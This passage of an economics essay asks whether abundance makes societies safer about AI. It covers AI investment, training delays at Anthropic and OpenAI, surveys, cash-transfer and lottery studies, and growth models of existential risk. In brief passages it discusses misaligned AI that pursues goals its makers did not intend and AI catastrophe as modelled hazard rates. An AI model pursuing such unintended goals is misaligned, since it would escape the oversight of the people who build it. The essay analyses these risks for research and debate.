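| Spending in 2026 | Share of output now | Share of 1950 output | Share of 1980 output |
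|---|---|---|---|
| US computing investment above its earlier average | 1.2% | 12% | 4% |
| All US computing investment | 2.5% | 25% | 8.5% |
| World AI infrastructure | 1.25% | 21% | 6% |

The United States spent about 14 per cent of its output on defence at the height of the Korean War, and about 5 per cent in 1980. The AI part of today's spending would have been almost as heavy a burden on Americans in 1950 as a war, and in 1980 it would have cost nearly as much as the armed forces. Governments can raise such sums when they are frightened enough. A few companies can now spend this much because they expect to profit from it, without asking taxpayers to give anything up.

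The calculation measures only the burden. No amount of money would have bought a modern chip in 1950, because someone first had to fund the seventy years of work that led to it.

### American and Chinese money

The American companies started out in much the same position as Bell Labs, with large profits from businesses that had few serious competitors, but their spending has now outgrown those profits. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the same four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in one quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending. The others drew on reserves or raised money. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed between 2025 and 2028.

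The state pays for a much larger share of AI investment in China than in the United States. Bank of America forecast in mid-2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) that year, with about 400 billion yuan coming from the government. The five big American companies spent roughly $380 billion on all their capital projects in 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. The two totals don't cover quite the same things, but China was probably spending about a quarter as much, with the state supplying around 60 per cent of the Chinese total.

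China is nevertheless close behind the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods. A country can therefore get near the frontier on a much smaller surplus when another country has paid to find out what works. But China cannot buy all the advanced chips it needs, partly because the United States restricts their export.

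Together, the five cases suggest that surplus is necessary, and that the amount required has risen. A war-damaged country could build a leading computer in 1951, when one laboratory was enough, but Chile in 1970 could not have paid for a modern data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that one large training campus costs $8.2 billion, which was about Chile's entire output that year in the dollars of the day. Beyond the minimum, the size of the surplus predicts the outcome poorly. OGAS was affordable but failed. The Fifth Generation also failed, although it was cheap for Japan, which had a competent government and excellent firms.

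Control over the money explains more. American computing had several patrons, so an inventor rejected by one could try another, and the courts stopped the richest patron from keeping the transistor to itself. Glushkov could turn only to the Soviet state, whose finance minister opposed him. But these five cases can't settle the matter, because they were chosen for their fame and differ in date, technology and politics as well as in money. Historians have also written far less about small projects that failed in rich countries. The American arrangements are easy to praise in hindsight, and people might now be praising MITI's patience if its inference machines had worked.

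### Whether surplus has bought caution

The older projects offer little evidence that richer builders are more careful. The Americans built SAGE because they feared Soviet bombers, and they responded to Japan's announcement with another billion dollars. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay its chief executive published on 30 November 2026, argues that the industry should slow down without stopping. The essay announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

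WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, and that Amodei said the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier.

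Anthropic's six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small largely because the company's other research continues during the delay. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

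Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the delay either, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It adds that Anthropic's October filing to go public had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The $81 billion is therefore less likely to have paid for the delay, since Anthropic decided on it before receiving the money, although the company was already well funded.

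OpenAI is a similar case. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), it paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway. Companies with this much money can evidently afford to wait a few weeks, but they still fear losing customers and researchers to rivals if they wait longer.

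The source of funding may also matter. Bell Labs could be patient because telephone customers had no other provider and regulators had approved the cost. Today's developers increasingly depend on investors who expect a return, and their chips lose value quickly. During a pause in training, the chips could still run existing models, but the new products that investors are paying for would be delayed. Investors may also force a slowdown themselves. In a November Bank of America survey reported by PYMNTS, 52 per cent of fund managers, worried about profits, expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

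## Surveys and experiments on how people behave when they have enough

The companies building advanced AI have more money than almost anyone, and so far their wealth has led to a few weeks of delay. But they are racing one another, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what the society around them wants. People who hope that abundance will make AI safer usually assume that people in general pay for more safety as they get richer, and that those who grow up while the economy is growing cooperate more. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good for everyday dangers, while the evidence for the second is thinner.

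### What people pay for safety

Economists measure the demand for safety with the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It is the amount of money a person would give up for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = payment ÷ reduction in the risk of death

Suppose a hazard kills one person in 100,000 each year, and each of 100,000 people would pay $85 to get rid of it. Together they would pay $8.5 million to prevent one death, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $8.5 million. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* explains that the life is statistical because it does not belong to any particular person. The figure is the sum of many small payments, not a price at which anyone would agree to die.

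Researchers can ask people in a survey what they would pay for a given cut in their risk of death, or they can look at what people do. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $850 more than an otherwise identical job, the workers who take it are accepting the risk at a rate of $8.5 million a life. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they name, and most people have a poor feel for tiny probabilities. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or unpleasant too, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra pay is for the danger. Still, the two methods give similar answers in the studies behind the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, which date from 2009 to 2023, and that agreement is somewhat reassuring.

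The recommended figures are $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world. The American and European figures are nearly equal even though Americans are considerably richer, so income is not the only influence. The figures also depend on the methods used. The OECD's 2012 figure for its member countries comes to $4.6 million after adjustment for inflation and growth, and it now recommends $7.1 million.

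The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. The OECD recommends using 1, so that a country with twice the income has twice the VSL, but it advises analysts to also try 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) uses surveys from many countries and estimates about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

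All of these numbers are above zero, so richer people do put a higher price on their own safety. But the price may rise more slowly than their income. If income is multiplied by some factor, the VSL is multiplied by that factor raised to the power of the elasticity. For a society that becomes ten times richer, this gives:

| Elasticity | New VSL | Share of income people would pay for the same cut in risk |
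|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times the old one | about a third of the old share |
| 1 | 10 times the old one | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times the old one | 3.2 times the old share |

For rich countries, which are the most likely to build advanced AI, the estimates are at or below 1. As people there got richer, they would spend more dollars on safety, but probably not a larger share of their income. This limit matters for economic models in which growing wealth pays for falling risk. Applying the estimates to much richer societies is also an extrapolation, since nobody has surveyed a country ten times as rich as America.

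The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what people will pay to protect themselves. Someone who buys a bicycle helmet gets the whole benefit, but safer AI protects everybody, so someone who pays for it gets only a tiny part of the benefit and would rather let others pay. Governments can get around this by making rules for everyone. The OECD cites a review of 115 major American regulations in which lower risks of death accounted for 70 per cent of the benefits, mainly through cleaner air. Regulators had long records of deaths from air pollution, but they have no comparable records for AI.

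### Who is nervous about AI

If richer people want more safety, they might also be warier of a powerful new technology. Attitudes to AI roughly follow that pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous on average, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited and more likely to think that AI does more good than harm. This may be because a family that already has good doctors and schools has less to gain from AI than one that lacks them, and more to lose if things go wrong.

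The pattern has exceptions. When the Pew Research Center asked people in several countries whether AI made them more concerned or more excited, only 16 per cent of South Koreans were mainly concerned, even though South Korea is rich. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece were mainly concerned, but so were about half in Brazil, which is much poorer.

Trust in government may explain the regional differences as well as income does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that South-East Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and also trust their own governments most to regulate it. People who expect their government to deal with the dangers can be optimistic at any income. People who are nervous about AI are also not necessarily willing to make sacrifices for safety. Ipsos found that many people are excited and nervous at once,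 and that workers on high incomes were more likely than those on low incomes to say AI had saved them time (70 per cent against 54). Being rich may therefore give people a reason to want AI sooner as well as a reason to fear it.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. Seven months earlier, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported overall shares of 63 and 2 per cent, so the majority opinion looks steady.

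The kind of safety these people want is less clear. Eight in ten respondents in Labow's report thought the government should prioritize protecting workers, and just as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. A VSL covers only the fear of death, not the fear of losing a job. Neither poll included a question about what people would give up for a slower pace. Most Americans want AI to slow down, yet American companies are spending more on it than anyone else, so a rich public's caution may have little effect on the people building it.

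### Growing up during growth

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one person or group can gain only at another's expense. People who believe this have little reason to expect much from cooperation. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of about 20,400 US residents, conducted between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents were asked how far they agreed that one side's gain is generally the other side's loss, in separate statements about ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, trading countries, and income classes.

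People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.51, and individual scores typically differed from it by about 0.2. Americans with the lowest incomes scored higher than those who were better off. People who ranked higher in income than their parents scored lower, but those who ranked below their parents did not score clearly higher.

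Older Americans also scored lower on zero-sum thinking than younger ones. This may be because they grew up when the incomes of the poorer half of the country were rising much faster than they have since 1970, or because people become less zero-sum with age. American data can't separate the two explanations, because Americans of the same age all grew up in the same national economy.

Countries boom at different times, so Chinoy and colleagues turned to the World Values Survey, which includes one question about whether people get rich at others' expense. They compared the answers of 91,029 people from many countries with the growth of income per head in each person's country during their first twenty years, controlling for age, birth year and country. People who grew up during faster growth tended to think in less zero-sum terms.

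The link is statistically solid but very small. Each extra percentage point of annual growth went with a score about 0.004 lower, so someone who grew up with 5 per cent growth instead of none would score about 0.02 lower. By comparison, immigrants in the American survey scored 0.05 lower than people without recent immigrant ancestors. The two surveys ask different questions, so the comparison is rough, but growth in youth seems to make little difference to the kind of citizens people become.

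Zero-sum thinkers were more opposed to immigration, but they were also more in favour of taxing the rich, universal health care and affirmative action. This makes sense if they think the rich got their money at the expense of the poor. If growth makes people less zero-sum, it might make them kinder to newcomers but also less willing to redistribute. Less support for redistribution would be a problem for a society in which machines do the work and most people live on a share of the proceeds.

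### Friedman's historical case

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that a society tends to become more tolerant, fairer and more democratic when living standards rise for most people, and that these gains are at risk when living standards stop rising.

Friedman's explanation is that people judge how well they are doing by comparing their lives with their own past and with the lives of others. While the economy grows, most people can be pleased with the first comparison, so they worry less about who is ahead. Once growth stops, they can feel successful only by doing better than someone else, and they become less willing to see outsiders catch up. This is close to Keynes's distinction between absolute and relative needs, except that in Friedman's account rivalry is less urgent while growth lasts.

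Friedman supported the claim with the histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In America, he linked the hard years before the mid-1890s to hostility towards immigrants and the spread of racial segregation, the long boom after the Second World War to the civil rights laws, and slow wage growth after 1973 to a less generous mood. Germany's democracy collapsed during the Depression of the early 1930s.

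Not all the cases fit Friedman's argument. Friedman himself treated the American Depression as an exception, since it produced the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and social insurance. He suggested that a disaster so widespread made people feel they were in it together. The 1920s also fit poorly, because the Ku Klux Klan reached its largest membership and Congress passed strict immigration quotas during a boom, although farmers were doing badly. Southern states kept taking the vote away from Black citizens for years after growth recovered in the late 1890s. Because there are so few episodes, and a historian has room to choose where each one starts and ends, a fair number could match by luck.

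Friedman's explanation is still worth taking seriously, but it depends on living standards rising, so it gives no reason to expect tolerance from a society that is rich but no longer growing richer. People born after growth stopped would have no poorer past to compare themselves with, so they could compare themselves only with their neighbours. The World Values Survey results are also about growth, and they can't show whether a high but steady income would have the same effect.

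### Giving people money

In a controlled trial, researchers choose at random who gets the money, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the money. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the most thorough American trial of guaranteed income. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. All participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Texas or Illinois. Their households earned about $30,000 a year on average, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by about 40 per cent.

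In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and their colleagues found that people who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the control group. The share who had a job or were looking for one was 2 percentage points lower. Recipients also earned about $1,500 a year less, or roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. A later version of the paper puts the loss of earnings at about $2,000 and the fall in that share at nearly 4 points. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did.

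Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, or about eight working days a year, and spent most of the freed time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in job quality, and no clear rise in education except perhaps among the youngest recipients. These results give little support to the hope that security would release a wave of study and invention, and even less to the fear that people would stop working.

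The same trial also provides evidence on safety and cooperation. Sarah Miller and her colleagues found in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that recipients bought a little more protection, spending about $20 a month more on medical care. Their physical health did not measurably improve, and an early fall in stress faded after the first year. Recipients gave more money to friends and relatives, but another paper from the trial found little change in their political views or participation. Three years of security at this level did not clearly make people more public-spirited.

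European trials were smaller or shorter. A German trial paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and they kept working about 40 hours a week, like the control group. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They worked slightly more than other unemployed people and, in a survey, reported more trust in other people and in institutions. The higher trust is these trials' most direct support for the idea that security encourages cooperation, but fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey, and the more contented ones may have been more likely to reply.

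### Lottery winners

Lotteries pay out far larger sums than any trial can afford, and they choose winners at random among people who hold the same number of tickets. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), by David Cesarini and his colleagues, found that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor a year less. Earnings fell immediately and stayed lower. Mikhail Golosov and his colleagues found a stronger response in the United States, where an extra $100 of wealth reduced a household's earnings by about $2.30 a year.

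Most winners of ordinary prizes therefore keep working, though somewhat less. Unlike Becker and Rayo's English gentlemen, they still have employers offering to pay them for every hour. Nobody would make that offer in a fully automated economy, so lottery studies probably understate how much leisure people would take in one. This makes the studies weaker evidence against Keynes's fifteen-hour week than they seem.

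Keynes also feared that people with nothing to do would break down. A famous 1978 study found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours, but the sample was far too small to rule out a real difference. In 2020, Erik Lindqvist and his colleagues studied thousands of Swedish lottery players and found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller.

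Swedish lottery winners did not live longer than other players, which is evidence against the idea that wealth buys safety. Cesarini and his colleagues could rule out an effect on death rates even a small fraction as large as the gap between rich and poor Swedes. Sweden's health care is mostly public, though, so winners may have had little extra protection left to buy. Some winners took more risk with their money, and a large prize made people who had owned no shares noticeably more likely to buy some. People with savings can afford to lose some money, and a rich society might likewise be more willing to accept the dangers of a risky technology.

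Winning the lottery does not seem to make people more generous in politics. In a study of 342 American winners, Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) found that bigger prizes made people more hostile to inheritance taxes and slightly less supportive of redistribution, but hardly changed their broader views about inequality.

### From a cash payment to an abundant society

No one has run an experiment on a whole human society with everything it needs, and people sometimes cite a mouse experiment instead. In 1968 the American researcher John Calhoun put eight mice in a pen with unlimited food and water and no predators. Their numbers rose to about 2,200, and then the mice fought, neglected their young and stopped breeding until the colony died out. Calhoun was studying crowding, and his results are at best evidence about overcrowded mice, though they get retold as a warning that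 comfort destroys societies. The mice had plenty of food but too little space, and they could not leave, build more room or limit their births before the pen filled up. Disease or inbreeding may also have contributed, since the colony descended from only four pairs.

The human studies have a different problem because the recipients still lived among people who had to work. Shops stayed open and rents stayed roughly the same because a thousand recipients are too few to affect them. Paying $12,000 a year to all of America's roughly 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, or a tenth of national output. People would have to pay taxes to fund this, and if everyone had more to spend, they would bid against one another for the same well-located houses. Alaska pays nearly all its residents a yearly dividend, but the sum is small and most adults there still need a job.

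People in the OpenResearch trial also knew the money would stop after three years, so it would not have been sensible to give up a career for it. Habits may also take much longer than three years to change. A person who works less while all their friends are at work has nobody to spend the afternoon with, and may lose status. If everyone had the time off, clubs and customs might grow up around it, and people might cut their hours much further than any trial suggests. They might also use the time to compete harder for status.

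## Economic models of growth and existential risk

Cash trials and lotteries are a poor guide to how fast an abundant society would choose to develop a dangerous technology, because the people who receive the money can't make that choice for their country. Economists have turned to models instead. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions or judgements, so the models work better as illustrations than as forecasts. But readers can trace the models' disagreements to their equations, and whether growth makes catastrophe more or less likely depends on a few assumptions.

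### Why faster growth could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to develop faster. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund.

They start with the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of survival is

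S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ dt

If a dangerous stage lasts 100 years with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year, X is 0.2 and a society has an 82 per cent chance of surviving it. If the society passed through the stage in 50 years at the same hazard rate, X would be 0.1 and its chance would rise to 90 per cent.

This works if the hazard depends on the technology a society has, such as nuclear weapons without a good defence against them, and not on the date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can then add up the risk over levels of technology (A) instead of over years:

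X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology improves, so 1/Ȧ is the time a society spends at each level of technology. Doubling the speed halves that time and therefore halves the risk.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk. State risk builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, and does not necessarily depend on the pace of invention. If twenty inventions each carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all of them is about 82 per cent, whether they arrive over 50 years or 100. Much of the disagreement about slowing down AI depends on which kind of risk people have in mind.

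If all the risk is state risk, the worst thing a society can do is stop developing technology. A society that stopped at a level where the risk of catastrophe was 0.2 per cent a year would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 500 years and a 2 per cent chance of lasting 2,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such setbacks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

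Long-run survival requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough for X to stay finite. If the rate doesn't fall that fast, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration can't make it more likely. Acceleration can still bring it sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. That matters because most people would rather their civilization lasted ten thousand years than three hundred.

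### Paying for safety out of growth

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that people who have grown rich will pay to reduce it. They imagine a planner who decides what fraction (x) of possible consumption people actually get. Choosing less than 1 means giving something up for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process or by paying for a system that detects new diseases. Consumption is then A × x, and the hazard rate is

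δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly new technology adds danger. If α is 1 and nobody does anything about safety, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard. The exponent β measures how much a sacrifice helps, so if β is 2, halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. Because β is larger than α, a society can always use new technology to make itself safer without becoming poorer. If technology doubles and people keep consuming what they did before, x halves, and the hazard ends up at 2 × ¼, or half its old level.

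The planner's choice also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows, which economists measure with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has an upper limit.

While people are fairly poor, they value consumption more than safety, so the planner leaves x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so the planner eventually starts to cut x. If γ is above 1, the hazard then falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and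 then falls as a country develops.

In their simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year from 1949, α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5. The hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these values to make the graph clear, so the shape of the curve matters more than the dates.

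In this simulation, the share of potential consumption that people actually consume (x) eventually falls by 1.2 per cent a year, while consumption itself still grows by 0.8 per cent. A century after the peak, people would be giving up more than two-thirds of what they could consume.

A γ above 1 is hard to reconcile with what people say they would pay for safety. It implies that the value of a statistical life rises by more than 1 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent, but estimates for rich countries put the increase at 1 per cent or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their value of γ from research on other behaviour, such as how people save and how much they work. One of these two bodies of evidence must be a poor guide to how a society would treat existential risk. Which one it is matters because, in their model, catastrophe is certain if γ is 1 or less, however fast the economy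 grows.

If γ is above 1, wealth has much the same effect on safety policy as patience. A planner who becomes twice as rich cuts risk roughly as much as one who halves their discount rate. People who can't persuade a government to care about the distant future might therefore get a similar result by making the country richer.

### When faster growth backfires

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster growth is fatal. Suppose the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves on a fixed schedule:

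δ = A × (1 + t)^(−2)

If technology follows A = (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Safeguards here improve as time passes, perhaps because institutions need time to learn, so faster technology gets further ahead of them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for slower economic growth on similar grounds.

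Growth lowers state risk only if it speeds up protection along with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about a balanced acceleration, which would bring forward vaccines as well as engineered viruses. An investment boom in AI alone is not balanced in this way. They also say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging engineered viruses may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything.

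For transition risk, they let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The new exponent, ζ, determines whether introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them one after another. If ζ is 1, neither introducing them together nor developing them faster changes the total risk. If ζ is above 1, introducing them together is more dangerous, for instance because nobody has time to learn from the first experiment before the second begins, and faster development raises the total risk. If ζ is below 1, faster development lowers the total risk.

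A planner changes these conditions. Once people are already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values from the simulation. This limit assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing wastewater for new diseases fits that assumption, since a single programme can catch a leak from any number of laboratories, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this advantage, and they call the overall effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous. Before people start making sacrifices, the limit is still 1. If all the risk comes from transitions, stopping completely is the safest choice, because society never takes the later steps.

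Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) revised the paper in December 2025 and again in January. They now describe a growth rate that minimizes risk, which they conclude is typically above zero and could easily be high. Faster growth can increase both consumption and safety up to that rate but reduces safety beyond it, so their claim is more cautious than a general case for speed.

### Objections to the first version

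Aschenbrenner began this work as a summer research fellow in Oxford and posted a draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. He already warned in the abstract of the 2020 version that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 model's link between risk and consumption. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, a society in the model endangers itself by consuming more, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. The difference matters because rich people who have all they need could easily cut back on dangerous consumption, but doing so would not reduce the risk from a virus that somebody has already learned to make.

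In the 2024 version the hazard rises with technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism, but it answers only the part about where danger comes from. Their planner can still suppress the danger of any technology with a bearable loss of consumption, because they assume that β is larger than α. If β were smaller, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. Anyone who doubts that money can control a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, has little reason to be reassured by the new version.

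According to the 2024 paper, a lasting acceleration squeezes the whole hazard curve for state risk into less time, including the peak, so the area under it shrinks however high the peak is. This is a good reply to a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* who worried that speeding up might not help if the peak of risk was very high or still a long way off. The worry is justified for a burst of progress that later fades and leaves society on its old schedule, because people would face a higher hazard for a while without reaching safety any sooner.

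Other readers asked about transition risk, which the later versions do cover, though without a clear answer.

### How large a gamble a rich society would take

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024) how much existential risk would be worth accepting in return for the benefits of AI. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He admits that he made up the 1 per cent.

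The decision depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Using the AI for one more year gains g, the extra growth, and costs δ × v, the risk multiplied by what people would lose. Society should therefore stop when

v = g/δ = 10% / 1% = 10

Under log utility, v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57 per cent, so society stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 per cent risk. If γ is 3, the accepted risk is 2 per cent. The results are just as sensitive to the annual risk of extinction. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, the stopping point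 is a v of 5. Americans have already passed that level, so they should never switch the AI on.

The same rule applies to societies at other levels of wealth. With γ at 2, v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to America's today. A society twice as rich as America has a v of 13 and wouldn't use the AI at all. A society half as rich has a v of 2.5 and would use it for about eleven years, accepting an 11 per cent chance of extinction. Wealth matters much less under log utility, where a society twice as rich as America would still accept a 28 per cent chance.

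In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk when they adopt AI, and he calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

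When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth only slightly more risk than fast growth, because wellbeing has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly near it. People may accept more risk in exchange for longer lives. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a person who expects to die of cancer or heart disease may accept a new risk of death if it makes those diseases less likely to kill them. This could undo much of the caution that comes with wealth, since rich people have most of the goods they want and would like more time to enjoy them.

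Giving more weight to future generations can make Jones's planner accept either less risk or more. If AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk falls, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because all those generations would live longer too. Jones points out that his models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people would find the first much worse and would accept far less risk than the figures in the table. The models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

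Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how much a society should pay to make AI safer. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 per cent of output a year. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when he estimates the United States gave up about 4 per cent of output to deal with a 0.3 per cent risk of death.

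The best level of safety spending depends on how well the spending works as well as on what people are willing to pay. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk (from 0 to 2 per cent), the share of it that people could remove and the effect of each dollar. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 per cent of output. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because there was little risk or little that money could do about it. These figures reflect only the interests of people alive today. They also depend heavily on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured, so Jones treated almost every possibility as equally likely.

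Growth may also create new dangers after AI has arrived. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider a case in which the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of danger. If consumption keeps doubling, the hazard keeps rising and humanity can't survive indefinitely. Catastrophe is also eventually certain in a version where the hazard has a fixed upper limit, because the hazard never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would notice the danger and spend resources to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner worry that people might lock in an AI's values before anyone realizes that consumption is dangerous, and that nobody would then be able to correct the mistake.

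### Buying time for safety research

Growth takes decades to make people much more cautious, and AI might develop faster than that. The AI Futures Project's worked example has only 18 months between an AI that automates coding and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year gets only 3 per cent richer in that time, so any caution that wealth brings would have to exist at the start.

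Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models those 18 months. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−K)

where F is how capable the AI is and K is the stock of safety knowledge (Gan writes it as S). The first term in the brackets is state risk and the second is transition risk. Each addition to safety knowledge cuts both by the same proportion, and it goes on protecting every later model.

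Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as a judgement rather than an estimate from data. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the AI is most capable and improving fastest.

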